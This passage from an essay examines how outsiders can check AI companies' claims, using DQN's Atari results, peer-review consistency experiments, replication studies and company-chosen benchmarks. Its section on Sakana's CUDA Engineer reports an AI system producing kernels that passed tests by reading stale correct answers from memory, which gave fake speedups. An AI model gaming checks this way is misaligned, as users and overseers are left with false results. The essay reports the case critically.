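The claim about results held up in a reduced form. It is reasonable to believe that RCN read 57% to 67% of puzzles in four styles, because the test images are public, the score is clearly defined, and the figures are so far below those in the company's press release that they are unlikely to be invented. The claim of 90% on a single style is also plausible, given what other specialized programs achieved, but much less public detail supports it.

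The paper provided the first substantial evidence for the method claim. It showed that a model with RCN's structure could learn from a handful of clean letters and then read heavily distorted strings, and the spacing test came out as the design would predict. But RCN and the convolutional network differed in structure, training examples and learning method, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered, or whether any part of RCN worked because it resembled the brain. Vicarious lists hierarchy among the features it took from neuroscience, but in the 2016 preprint Lou and colleagues beat PhotoOCR with a model that had no hierarchy, so it was not essential, at least for reading single words in photographs.

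The paper gave the generality claim little support, and Vicarious had by then become more careful about it. In its 2017 post, the company called the work "a small step" and cited Douglas Hofstadter's view that a program would need full-scale artificial intelligence to handle letterforms as flexibly as people do. Even if Hofstadter is right, RCN did not show that flexibility, since it was well behind people on reCAPTCHA. A human-level score on one CAPTCHA style cannot be the flexibility he meant, because the network built by Yousef and colleagues matched people on reCAPTCHA and is plainly not a general intelligence.

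The paper showed some breadth within vision. George and colleagues report using RCN to classify, separate, complete and generate shapes without training it for each task, and they accept that such a model may perform worse than specialized ones in the short term. Brenden Lake, a New York University researcher who was not involved, told Axios that the letters RCN generated showed it was "definitely grasping some important structure." He considered object recognition a more important problem than CAPTCHAs, because people do it every second of the day and technology companies depend on it.

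## What preprints, peer review and open code each catch

Many critics of Vicarious's 2013 announcement wanted a peer-reviewed paper. But a company can let outsiders check its work in other ways, and peer review has weaknesses. DeepMind is a good comparison because it was also a small startup that wanted to build AGI. According to Ben Goertzel, it had about 60 employees and, like Vicarious, had money from the investment firm Founders Fund. DeepMind released a preprint on December 19, 2013, seven weeks after Vicarious's announcement.

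### Seven Atari games in a preprint

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes neural networks trained to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The method, called the deep Q-network (DQN), combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The network receives the last four frames as small gray images. For each possible action a in the current situation s, it outputs a number, Q(s, a), that estimates the total future reward if the program takes that action and plays as well as possible afterward. The program usually takes the action with the highest number.

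Training relies on an equation that links each estimate to the next one:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here Q* is the correct value, E is an average over possible outcomes, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network gives a move a value of 5, the move earns 1 point, the best next move has a value of 6, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and training moves the network's estimate from 5 toward 6.4.

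Learning from frames in the order they occur can fail badly, because consecutive frames are very similar and the network's actions determine which frames come next. DQN therefore stores the most recent million frames and trains on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay.

The preprint included a full table of average scores. The "earlier methods" column below gives the better score of two learning programs, Sarsa and Contingency. The last column shows DQN's score on a scale where random play is 0% and the human expert is 100%.

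| Game | Random play | Earlier methods | DQN | Human expert | DQN relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

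This gave outsiders far more to check than Vicarious's "up to 90%." Other researchers had built the test environment and published scores on it, so DeepMind was testing DQN on the kind of benchmark Yann LeCun had asked Vicarious for. The earlier methods also had some help that DQN lacked, because they received each of the console's 128 colors as a separate input, which often separates the objects in a game. Mnih and colleagues also reported the one comparison they lost, on Space Invaders, where a program that evolved its strategies scored 1,720 in its best game and DQN's best was 1,075.

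Careful readers of the preprint could also find overly generous wording. Mnih and colleagues called DQN "close to human performance" on Beam Rider, although its score was only about halfway between those of random play and the human expert. They wrote in the introduction that they kept all settings the same across the games, but later explained that they had changed one for Space Invaders. DQN normally saw every fourth frame, which made the blinking lasers invisible, so the team used every third frame instead. The change was minor and sensible, and readers know about it only because the preprint described the method in detail.

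The preprint's table is also useful for correcting later accounts. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits the 2013 work with human-level play in six games, but the table shows that DQN beat all previous methods in six games and the human expert in only three.

DQN was much less data-efficient than a person. It trained on 10 million frames per game, or at least 46 hours of play at normal speed, while the human expert had about two hours with each game.

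### What publication in Nature added

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, about a month after the preprint and 13 months before the peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature*. That March, Goertzel put the price at about $500 million. Google did not wait for peer review, and the preprint may not have mattered much to it either, since a buyer can ask to see a company's work in private. Other researchers had no such access, so the preprint mattered far more to them.

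The *Nature* paper extended the tests to 49 games. DQN did better than previous machine learning methods in 43 of them, according to *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), a post by DeepMind researchers Kumaran and Hassabis. That is 88% of the games, compared with 86% of the seven in the preprint, which helps answer the worry that the company had picked games that suited its program. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind had improved the program in the meantime. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the new version calculated its training targets with a frozen copy of the network, updated only occasionally, so that the targets did not shift with every adjustment.

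The same survey says that DQN exceeded human-level performance in 29 of the 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis say only that it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in more than half the games. The count of 29 probably uses this lower threshold, in which case the survey overstates the result. DQN struggled with games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are rare and a player has to plan far ahead.

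The paper also provided better evidence for the method claim. When DeepMind's researchers switched off experience replay, performance dropped severely. This kind of test, called an ablation, shows which part of a design matters more clearly than Vicarious's comparison of RCN with a very different neural network could. Kumaran and Hassabis described experience replay as "neurobiologically inspired" and compared it to the way the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, reactivates recent experiences during rest. In the preprint, Mnih and colleagues had justified experience replay on statistical grounds and credited it to a 1993 report on robot learning. The ablation doesn't support the comparison with the hippocampus, because shuffling the training examples would help for those statistical reasons whether or not brains do something similar.

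DeepMind released its code for noncommercial use with the *Nature* paper. By then, outside researchers could use DQN as a baseline. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), for example, compared DeepMind's type of network with networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and the two kinds achieved comparable results in three games.

Neither version of the DQN paper gave much support to the claim of generality. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent" and imagined asking a Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The learning procedure worked across many games but, as *Learning to Play* notes, a network trained on one game could not play another well.

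It is hard to say how much the referees at *Nature* contributed to these improvements. Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they had attempted seven games "so far," so they would probably have tested more anyway. Outsiders had most of what they needed to judge the result 14 months before the journal published it, whereas Vicarious's readers waited four years for both the details and the review.

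### When two committees judge the same paper

In 2021, NeurIPS repeated an experiment on peer review that it had first run in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the second experiment, which was larger, and its committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers. The table combines figures from both teams.

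| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Acceptance therefore carries some information. In 2021, a committee was about 3.3 times as likely to accept a paper that the other committee had accepted as one that the other had rejected. But acceptance is weak evidence about any particular paper, since different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

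Not all the disagreement reflects badly on the reviewers. Many papers were near the borderline, and disagreement falls to 16.0% if one ignores decisions that a committee had marked as easy to move up or down. Reviewers also have to judge whether work is new and interesting as well as correct. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after allowing for how harshly each person marks, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They also point out that consistency isn't the same as accuracy. For example, two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers according to the length of their reference lists.

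The 2021 experiment also provides a little evidence on how often reviewers miss serious errors, which matters more when the paper reports a company's breakthrough. The organizers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, and they rejected four papers for that reason. The two committees made 401 acceptances between them, so about 1% of these were of papers in which the other committee found a fatal flaw. The true rate of missed errors must be higher, because this figure excludes flaws that both committees overlooked. Some of the committee chairs who later compared the two sets of reviews said that one committee had found incorrect proofs, flawed methods or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

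Reviewers appear to be better at filtering out weak work than at identifying the best. Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years and found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the accepted papers. Rejected papers with higher scores did receive more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, but if review at *Science* works similarly, publication in 2017 was decent evidence that RCN was serious research and much weaker evidence that it was a breakthrough.

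### What happened when outsiders reran the experiments

The main evidence on how public code and data affect replication is Gundersen and colleagues' study of 30 AI papers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Their replication success rate was 86% for papers with public code and data, and 33% for papers with only public data.

The team did not attempt any papers with neither, so there is no success rate for them. One of the eight papers it excluded for lack of data or hardware was DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The exclusion shows that a famous, peer-reviewed paper can be impractical for a small university team to check, but it is not evidence that the AlphaGo results were wrong.

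The difference between 86% and 33% is probably real but quite uncertain. The 95% Wilson intervals are 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and 15% to 58% for papers with only data. If releasing code made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 3% of the time. Authors who release their code may also be more careful, so the gap might not be entirely due to the code. Coakley and colleagues applied the two rates, which come from only 22 papers, to the whole field and estimated that the annual number of reproducible papers had risen from about 305 in 2014 to 7,265 in 2024.

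The team counted a paper as fully reproduced if every experiment they completed within their 40-hour limit agreed with the original, even if they hadn't finished the others. For one such paper, they completed only one of ten experiments. They finished all the experiments for only three papers, none of which had released code.

Gundersen and colleagues classed a paper as having public code if its authors had released the method for at least one experiment, and they tested only the experiments that the code covered. Under this approach, Vicarious's *Science* paper could have counted as reproduced once someone had rerun its handwritten-digit classifier, even though nobody would have checked the 66.6% result on reCAPTCHA.

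The kind of code also matters. Two papers came with only compiled software, which a user can run but not read, and the team could not reproduce either of them. Compiled software is fine for a blind test of a score, but it doesn't help much in showing an outsider how the result was produced. Messy or incomplete code did not seem to prevent replication. Problems with data were worse. In five cases the team found that the online dataset did not match the one in the paper, and all five replications failed.

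In a table in the study's own preprint, Gundersen and colleagues mistakenly marked one paper as a failure, although all six experiments they had completed on it agreed with the original. In the published version, they list it as a success, which fits the totals in their text. Readers of the preprint could find the mistake themselves, because the table gives the results for every paper.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

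Open code let outsiders catch a much more serious error in February 2025. Sakana AI, a startup in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used large language models to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. CUDA is the chipmaker Nvidia's platform for such programs. Most AI researchers rely on the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a free software library. Sakana said its system produced kernels for common operations that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. The claimed result had practical value because faster kernels would make AI models cheaper to train and run.

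Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave more modest results in the accompanying report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*. The system's kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those and 1.34 times on all 250. The gains of 50 times or more came from a few operations, and a results page from Lange and colleagues listed gains of 381 and 147 times for two of them. As with Vicarious's "up to 90%," the company had advertised its best results rather than its typical ones. This is especially risky when a program does the scoring, because a scoring fault can easily produce the most impressive number in the table.

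With its report, dated Thursday, February 20, Sakana released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, and people began trying them at once. One user found that a kernel ran three times slower than the original code, according to Kowatek's news report *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in the code. He added that Sakana had run its benchmark twice "with wildly different results," which he said should have made the company stop and think. Import AI (2025) reported that another user examined the kernels and found that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation used memory.

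Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later described a common trick of this type. The kernel does no work, but the evaluation program reads its answer from memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation, so the kernel passes the test and is very fast. Sakana's system repeatedly generated kernels and kept the fastest ones that passed, so it was bound to favor any that passed without doing the work, even if the language models intended no deception.

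Sakana published a correction on Friday, one day after the date of the report. It admitted that a memory exploit had allowed the system "to avoid checking for correctness" in a number of cases (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*), apologized, and promised a revised paper. Before the announcement, the company had caught the system reusing PyTorch's results and thrown those tests out, so it knew that this kind of cheating was possible. Its chief executive, David Ha, soon said that the real improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level," or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times (Nikkei Asia, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*).

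In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks that kernels could pass by exploiting loopholes. They also showed kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times and built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel under varied conditions. Sakana AI has replaced the original announcement on its website with this paper's abstract, and the page contains neither the claim of a 10- to 100-fold speedup nor the apology.

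With the code open, outsiders took about a day to find a fault that the company had missed. Conference reviewers probably would not have found it without running the kernels. But releasing the code helped only because people read it and tried it in their own programs. Someone who only reran Sakana's evaluation might have got the same false speedups and declared the result reproduced.

The faulty kernels also remained in circulation. More than a year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own system with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers had to start with the fastest kernel that Sakana had marked as correct, check whether it gamed the test, and move on to the next one if it did.

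### Results that anyone can check

Some results hardly need reviewers or replication. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard University, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find the counterexample (Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). The conjecture dates from 1939. According to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*, the counterexample was 216 characters long and Alpöge announced it in a tweet.

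The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If it is not zero at a point, the map is reversible close to that point. According to the conjecture, a map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole. Baez (2026) gives the counterexample as

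F(x, y, z) = (y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y).

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversible. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this for two of the points. Putting in (0, 0, −1/4) immediately gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both xy + 1 and 3xy + 4 equal −1/2, and the three parts of the answer are

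9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4,

−27/8 + 39/8 − 12/8 = 0,

2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0.

The determinant takes more work by hand, but standard algebra software can calculate it exactly.

The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with the proof software Isabelle and dated their work July 20, the day they give for the announcement. They report that checks in another system, Lean, appeared the same day. A tweet from an employee of the company that made the model would normally be very weak evidence, but this one contained everything needed to check the claim.

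Sakana's kernels are harder to verify than a counterexample, even though anyone can run and time them. One example is enough to disprove a general statement, but a kernel has to give the right answer for every input that users might supply. Sakana's tests covered only a few inputs, and the program that ran them had a bug. A success rate like Vicarious's 90% is also a claim about many cases, so one solved CAPTCHA cannot establish it. To check such claims, outsiders need a fair sample of new cases, which independent testers such as ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI, try to provide.

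The algebra also can't show how the result came about. Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The formula doesn't show how much guidance the model received, or how many other conjectures people had tried with the same model without success. Anyone using the counterexample as evidence of general intelligence would need to know both.

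## Benchmarks and opponents chosen by the company

A company can report an accurate score, release everything needed to reproduce it, and still give a misleading impression if it picked both the test and the opponents. Numenta, Vicarious, VERSES AI and Logical Intelligence have each set up and won a contest that suited their own method. Some of these wins were informative anyway, but others looked impressive mainly because the company had left out an obvious rival, which in one case was a strategy from 1977.

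### How Numenta scored early warnings

In May 2014 Yann LeCun said that, as far as he could tell, nobody had shown Numenta's hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) to be "anywhere close to state of the art on any serious task," as FastML quotes him. He thought Jeff Hawkins had the right intuition but had greatly underestimated the difficulty of turning it into a working system.

Seventeen months later, Numenta published its own test, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) describes a collection of 58 data files with about 365,000 readings from servers, industrial machines, social media and other sources. A detector goes through each file in order and raises an alarm when the readings look abnormal. The paper's acknowledgments include Ian Danforth, who had urged Numenta's mailing list in 2013 to compete on accepted problems.

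The company had a good reason for not using an existing scoring method. Standard measures count how many anomalies a detector finds, regardless of when it finds them, but a warning hours before a machine breaks down is more useful than one afterward.

Lavin and Ahmad therefore drew a window around each anomaly that people had labeled. The windows in a file together cover 10% of it, so a file of 20,000 readings with two anomalies has two windows of 1,000 readings each. Only the first alarm inside a window counts, and its value depends on how early it comes:

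σ(y) = 2/(1 + e^(5y)) − 1

Here y is the distance from the end of the window, in window lengths, and is negative inside the window. An alarm scores almost 1 near the start of the window, about 0.85 at the labeled anomaly in the middle (y = −0.5), and 0 at the end. After the window, the score falls toward −1.

Their worked example has five alarms. The first comes before the window and has a value of −1. The next two fall inside it, and the earlier of these is worth 0.9999 while the other doesn't count. The fourth comes shortly after the window (−0.8093) and the fifth long after it (−1). Lavin and Ahmad give the total as 0.6909, which implies that a false alarm has a weight of 0.11:

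0.9999 − 0.11 × (1 + 0.8093 + 1) = 0.6909

A detector loses a full point for each anomaly it misses. Catching an anomaly early instead of missing it therefore improves the score about as much as avoiding 18 false alarms. The final score rescales the total over all files so that a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

HTM came first in 2015 under these standard weights and under two alternatives that penalized false alarms or missed anomalies more heavily. The table compares the standard scores with those on the scoreboard that Numenta later maintained.

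| Detector | 2015 paper | Later scoreboard |
|---|---|---|
| ARTime | – | 74.9 |
| Numenta HTM | 64.7 | 69.7 to 70.5 |
| CAD OSE | – | 69.9 |
| Twitter ADVec | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Windowed Gaussian | – | 39.6 |
| Etsy Skyline | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Random numbers | 16.8 | 11.0 (average) |

The opponents in 2015 were free tools that Twitter and the online marketplace Etsy had developed for commercial use. They were natural choices for a company selling to the same customers, but they weren't especially strong. Windowed Gaussian, which only checks whether a reading is unusual compared with recent ones, later scored higher than Etsy's Skyline. Lavin and Ahmad acknowledged that they had left many methods untested.

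The scores are also somewhat too high. Each detector gives every reading a number between 0 and 1, and a search then picks the alarm threshold that gives the best score on the whole dataset. Since the same labels determine both the threshold and the score, even random numbers scored 16.8 points. Every detector had this advantage, so it doesn't explain why HTM won.

To its credit, Numenta then released the data, code and detailed results, invited outsiders to compete, and ran a competition in 2016. According to a February 2022 thread on Numenta's forum, an outside method, ARTime, had taken the lead, and the company's own scoreboard shows HTM in second place.

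The open benchmark also let outsiders investigate why HTM scored well. fxai's *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016), a blog post by an independent HTM developer, describes a simpler version of HTM that scored 64.6 when Numenta's had 65.3. This version predicted each reading from the current state alone, without the memory for longer sequences that is central to HTM as a theory of the brain. Adding that memory back lowered the score, although fxai conceded that the new code might contain subtle mistakes. HTM's score also depended on a final statistical step that judges whether its prediction errors are unusual for the data stream. Without that step, HTM gets only 53.6 on Numenta's scoreboard, and five outside methods score higher. Numenta's claim about its result was sound, but the result provided little support for the claim that a brain-like sequence memory had produced the score.

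### What critics found in the benchmark

Singh and Olinsky published a detailed critique of the scoring in 2017. According to *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018), they objected that users have to set the window size in advance, that the scoring function is ambiguous and contains unexplained constants, and that the score has no lower limit.

In Lavin and Ahmad's general formula, the weights for correct and false alarms are part of σ. The formula gives zero at the end of the window, as they say it should, only if these weights are 1 and −1. Carrasco, López and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance*, list 1 and −1 as the default weights. But applying a full penalty for each false alarm would change the total in the worked example from 0.6909 to −1.81. A researcher who relied only on the printed formula could easily calculate the wrong score, though the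 released code would resolve the ambiguity.

Carrasco and colleagues also report Singh and Olinsky's complaint that the benchmark rewards detectors too much for avoiding false alarms and lets them miss too many anomalies. For example, a detector that caught half of the anomalies at the earliest possible moment and never raised a false alarm would score 50, more than Twitter's or Etsy's tool. The blogger fxai had the opposite complaint, that the standard weights penalize false alarms too little. Both may be right about different users. A factory can accept many unnecessary inspections to prevent one breakdown, whereas someone who monitors thousands of servers will soon start ignoring alarms if too many are false. Lavin and Ahmad offered three sets of weights for this reason.

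Wu and Keogh (2020) made a more serious criticism in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*. They examined four popular benchmarks, including Numenta's and Yahoo's, and recommended that researchers abandon all four. They considered a problem trivial if a single line of code could solve it using only basic operations, such as averages and differences. For example, one line can flag any reading that differs from the previous one by more than a fixed amount. By this standard, most of Numenta's examples and 316 of Yahoo's 367 series were trivial.

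Users of Numenta's forum discussed the criticism in a thread that shares the paper's title, *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*. One replied that the same line of code would have to work on all 58 files, and that this was the benchmark's real difficulty. The reply has some force, because Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each series in Yahoo's data, while Numenta requires one threshold for every file. Windowed Gaussian is nearly as simple as Wu and Keogh's one-line programs and scored only 39.6, so a benchmark can consist mostly of easy files and still be hard for a single method.

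The objection about incorrect labels is harder to answer. One of Numenta's best-known files records demand for taxis in New York City from July 2014 to January 2015. It has five labeled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that seemed equally unusual, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that flagged these events would lose points for false alarms. Wu and Keogh also attributed the "marathon" anomaly to the end of daylight saving time, which fell on the same day. The first forum user to respond had told others not to worry much about the paper, but admitted to having been too harsh after looking at the taxi data.

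Wu and Keogh were not entirely neutral either. They released a replacement set of test data, and their example of how researchers should compare methods showed a technique Keogh had helped develop outperforming a deep learning system on a noisy heart recording. But anyone can check their main evidence by plotting the data.

Their criticism also covered benchmarks from Yahoo and NASA, so these flaws were not limited to startups or companies promoting their own methods. Researchers are still dealing with these problems. *PaAno* (2026) criticizes inconsistent labels and scoring rules that inflate results in this field, and uses a corrected benchmark.

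### Schema Networks and the moved paddle

For its next system after the CAPTCHA reader, Vicarious chose a more demanding opponent, deep reinforcement learning. The peer-reviewed paper *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Breakout had been the best game for DeepMind's deep Q-network relative to a human player.

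Kansky and colleagues tested whether a program could apply what it had learned in Breakout to slightly different versions of the game. They created five variations. One moved the paddle, one added a wall in the middle, and the others changed the bricks, the target or the number of balls. People who can play Breakout adapt easily to such changes. The researchers report that a Schema Network trained on the standard game could play the variations without further training. It also learned faster and transferred its knowledge better than two deep learning methods, A3C and Progressive Networks, the latter designed for transfer.

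A Schema Network represents a game as a list of entities, such as bricks and the paddle, and describes each of them by attributes such as its position. It learns rules called schemas, which predict the next moment from the current one. A schema might predict that a ball moving up will move down after meeting a brick. All the conditions of a schema have to hold before it applies, but when several schemas predict the same event, any one of them is enough. If two independent schemas each have a probability of 0.5 of applying, the event has a probability of

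1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

The program chooses its moves by working backward from a reward through the chain of causes that could produce it. A rule about balls and bricks remains true wherever the paddle is, so moving the paddle does little harm. A network that has learned which move suits each arrangement of the screen may play worse after such a change.

This explanation makes sense, but the Schema Network had a large advantage over any program that receives only the screen image. Kansky and colleagues assume that a separate vision system has already found and tracked the entities in each image, while the other program has to discover that the ball and the paddle are objects. Even if a competing program were given the same entities, it would still have to learn that objects behave alike everywhere on the screen. A Schema Network assumes this from the start because it applies each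 schema at every position.

The variations also suited the method. They rearranged the objects but did not change the ball's movement or the sources of reward, which are what schemas describe. Changing how the ball bounces would have made the learned rules wrong. The learning procedure also requires data without contradictions, and a game with more randomness can produce contradictions because the same situation can lead to different outcomes.

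Kansky and colleagues have good evidence that knowledge of objects and causes helps a program adapt to a rearranged game. In their abstract, they call learning causal relationships "essential" on the path to generally intelligent systems, a much broader claim than six versions of Breakout can support. The comparison was still useful because it showed that an excellent score on a familiar game can hide a weakness most people would not expect.

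### VERSES AI plays Mastermind

In December 2023, VERSES AI published an open letter to OpenAI, invoking OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. A year later, VERSES (2024) reported that an agent built with its product, Genius, had beaten OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of the leading reasoning models, at the code-breaking game Mastermind.

In Mastermind, one player chooses a hidden row of colored pegs and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the guesser learns how many pegs have the right color in the right place and how many have the right color in the wrong place. VERSES used four positions, six colors and a limit of ten guesses. Its blog post *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind* gives more details.

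| | Genius | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Codes found in 100 games | 100 | 71 |
| Average guesses | 5.6 | 6.1 (successful games only) |
| Total time | 5 minutes 18 seconds | 12.5 hours |
| Total cost | $0.05 (estimated) | $263 |

These figures are less remarkable than they look because Genius played the standard version of the game, with four positions and six colors, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth solved in 1977. His strategy finds every possible code in at most five guesses, while Genius needed more than five on average.

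Knuth's strategy is simple enough for a short program. There are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible codes, and each hint rules some of them out. For every possible guess, the program counts the codes that could remain after the least helpful hint, and it chooses the guess with the smallest count. If the opening guess is four red pegs, the least helpful hint is that the code contains no red, which leaves 5⁴ = 625 codes. Two red and two blue pegs are better, because the least helpful hint, that neither color appears, leaves 4⁴ = 256. Genius began all 100 games with two red and two blue pegs, the pattern Knuth recommended.

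A competent Mastermind program should therefore solve every game within ten guesses, so a perfect success rate is not evidence of unusual reasoning ability. The contest did show that o1-preview played badly. VERSES excluded failed games from the averages, which favored its rival. If each of o1-preview's 29 failures counts as ten guesses, its average rises from 6.1 to about 7.2. VERSES said it used the preview version because OpenAI didn't yet offer developers the full o1 model in a form that VERSES could test.

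The claim that Genius was 5,260 times cheaper is less reliable. Its cost of five cents was a rough estimate, and doubling it to ten cents would halve the ratio. The claim also compared the cost of running Genius on the company's own laptop with the retail price of OpenAI's service. The effective sample was also smaller than the number of games, because 25 of them used the same code, and repeating a code reveals almost nothing new about a program that plays consistently.

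VERSES's chief executive, Gabriel René, said the Mastermind game showed the understanding of cause and effect needed for cybersecurity, fraud detection and financial forecasting. But the hints in Mastermind are always accurate, so each one reliably rules out codes, and nothing changes between guesses. Fraud investigators have to work with missing and misleading information about people trying to avoid detection.

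### From Atari to Gameworld

In late 2024, VERSES also told investors that it would present early results from a more widely used benchmark, in which a program had to learn directly from pixels, with the score as its only reward. In its Mastermind announcement, the company referred to forthcoming results on "Atari 10k." In a later update, it said it had shown that its approach could handle challenges like Atari with much less computing power and data, and that a fuller report would follow.

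The preprint *AXIOM* (2025) presents results on Gameworld 10k, a set of simple games designed by VERSES. AXIOM learns to describe a game as a collection of objects and adds components to its model when the existing ones no longer fit its observations. It uses Bayesian statistics and no neural networks. Each program in the comparison could take only 10,000 steps per game, a tiny fraction of the experience DeepMind's deep Q-network had in training. AXIOM outperformed the deep learning methods the researchers chose for comparison and had about a tenth as many parameters as standard models.

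AXIOM's test was a better contest than Mastermind because the opponents also learned from experience and the strict limit on steps directly tested the claim of data efficiency. AXIOM also works from raw pixels, so it does not need the ready-made list of entities that gave Vicarious's Schema Network an advantage.

But replacing Atari with Gameworld removed a useful check. Researchers had published Atari scores for more than a decade, and the developers of rival methods had strong reasons to get the best results they could. On a new benchmark, readers depend on VERSES to have configured the rival methods well. The games may also suit AXIOM, because it has built-in assumptions about how objects move and interact. The preprint describes these "structured priors" as a strength, which is reasonable, but they make it hard to know whether the method would do as well on games with cluttered backgrounds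 or objects that change shape. Atari results, even poor ones, would have helped readers judge this.

### Sudoku without a Sudoku solver

In January 2026 Logical Intelligence announced its Kona 1.0 model in a press release, saying in the headline that it signaled "Early Steps Toward AGI." The company also announced in the release that LeCun had joined its leadership. In 2014 he had advised people to respond to claims about AGI by asking for error rates on standard tests. The company's first public demonstration was a Sudoku contest against large language models.

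In Sudoku, the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that, after about a week of public use, Kona had solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in an average of 0.3 seconds. The language models solved 2% overall, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%.

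Kona is an energy-based model, which means it gives each complete candidate grid a number, called its energy, that is low when the grid obeys the rules. Suppose, for simplicity, the energy is the number of repeated digits. A grid with two 7s in one row would have an energy of at least 1, and the program would adjust the grid until the energy reached 0. Kona adjusts the grid in an internal numerical representation rather than changing one digit at a time. A language model writes its answer in sequence, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the grid.

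The company did not compare Kona, which failed on almost 4% of the puzzles, with an ordinary Sudoku program. Such a program puts a permitted digit in an empty cell, continues to the next, and goes back to try another digit whenever it gets stuck. Given enough time, this method, called backtracking, solves every valid puzzle, and modern computers usually need only a fraction of a second.

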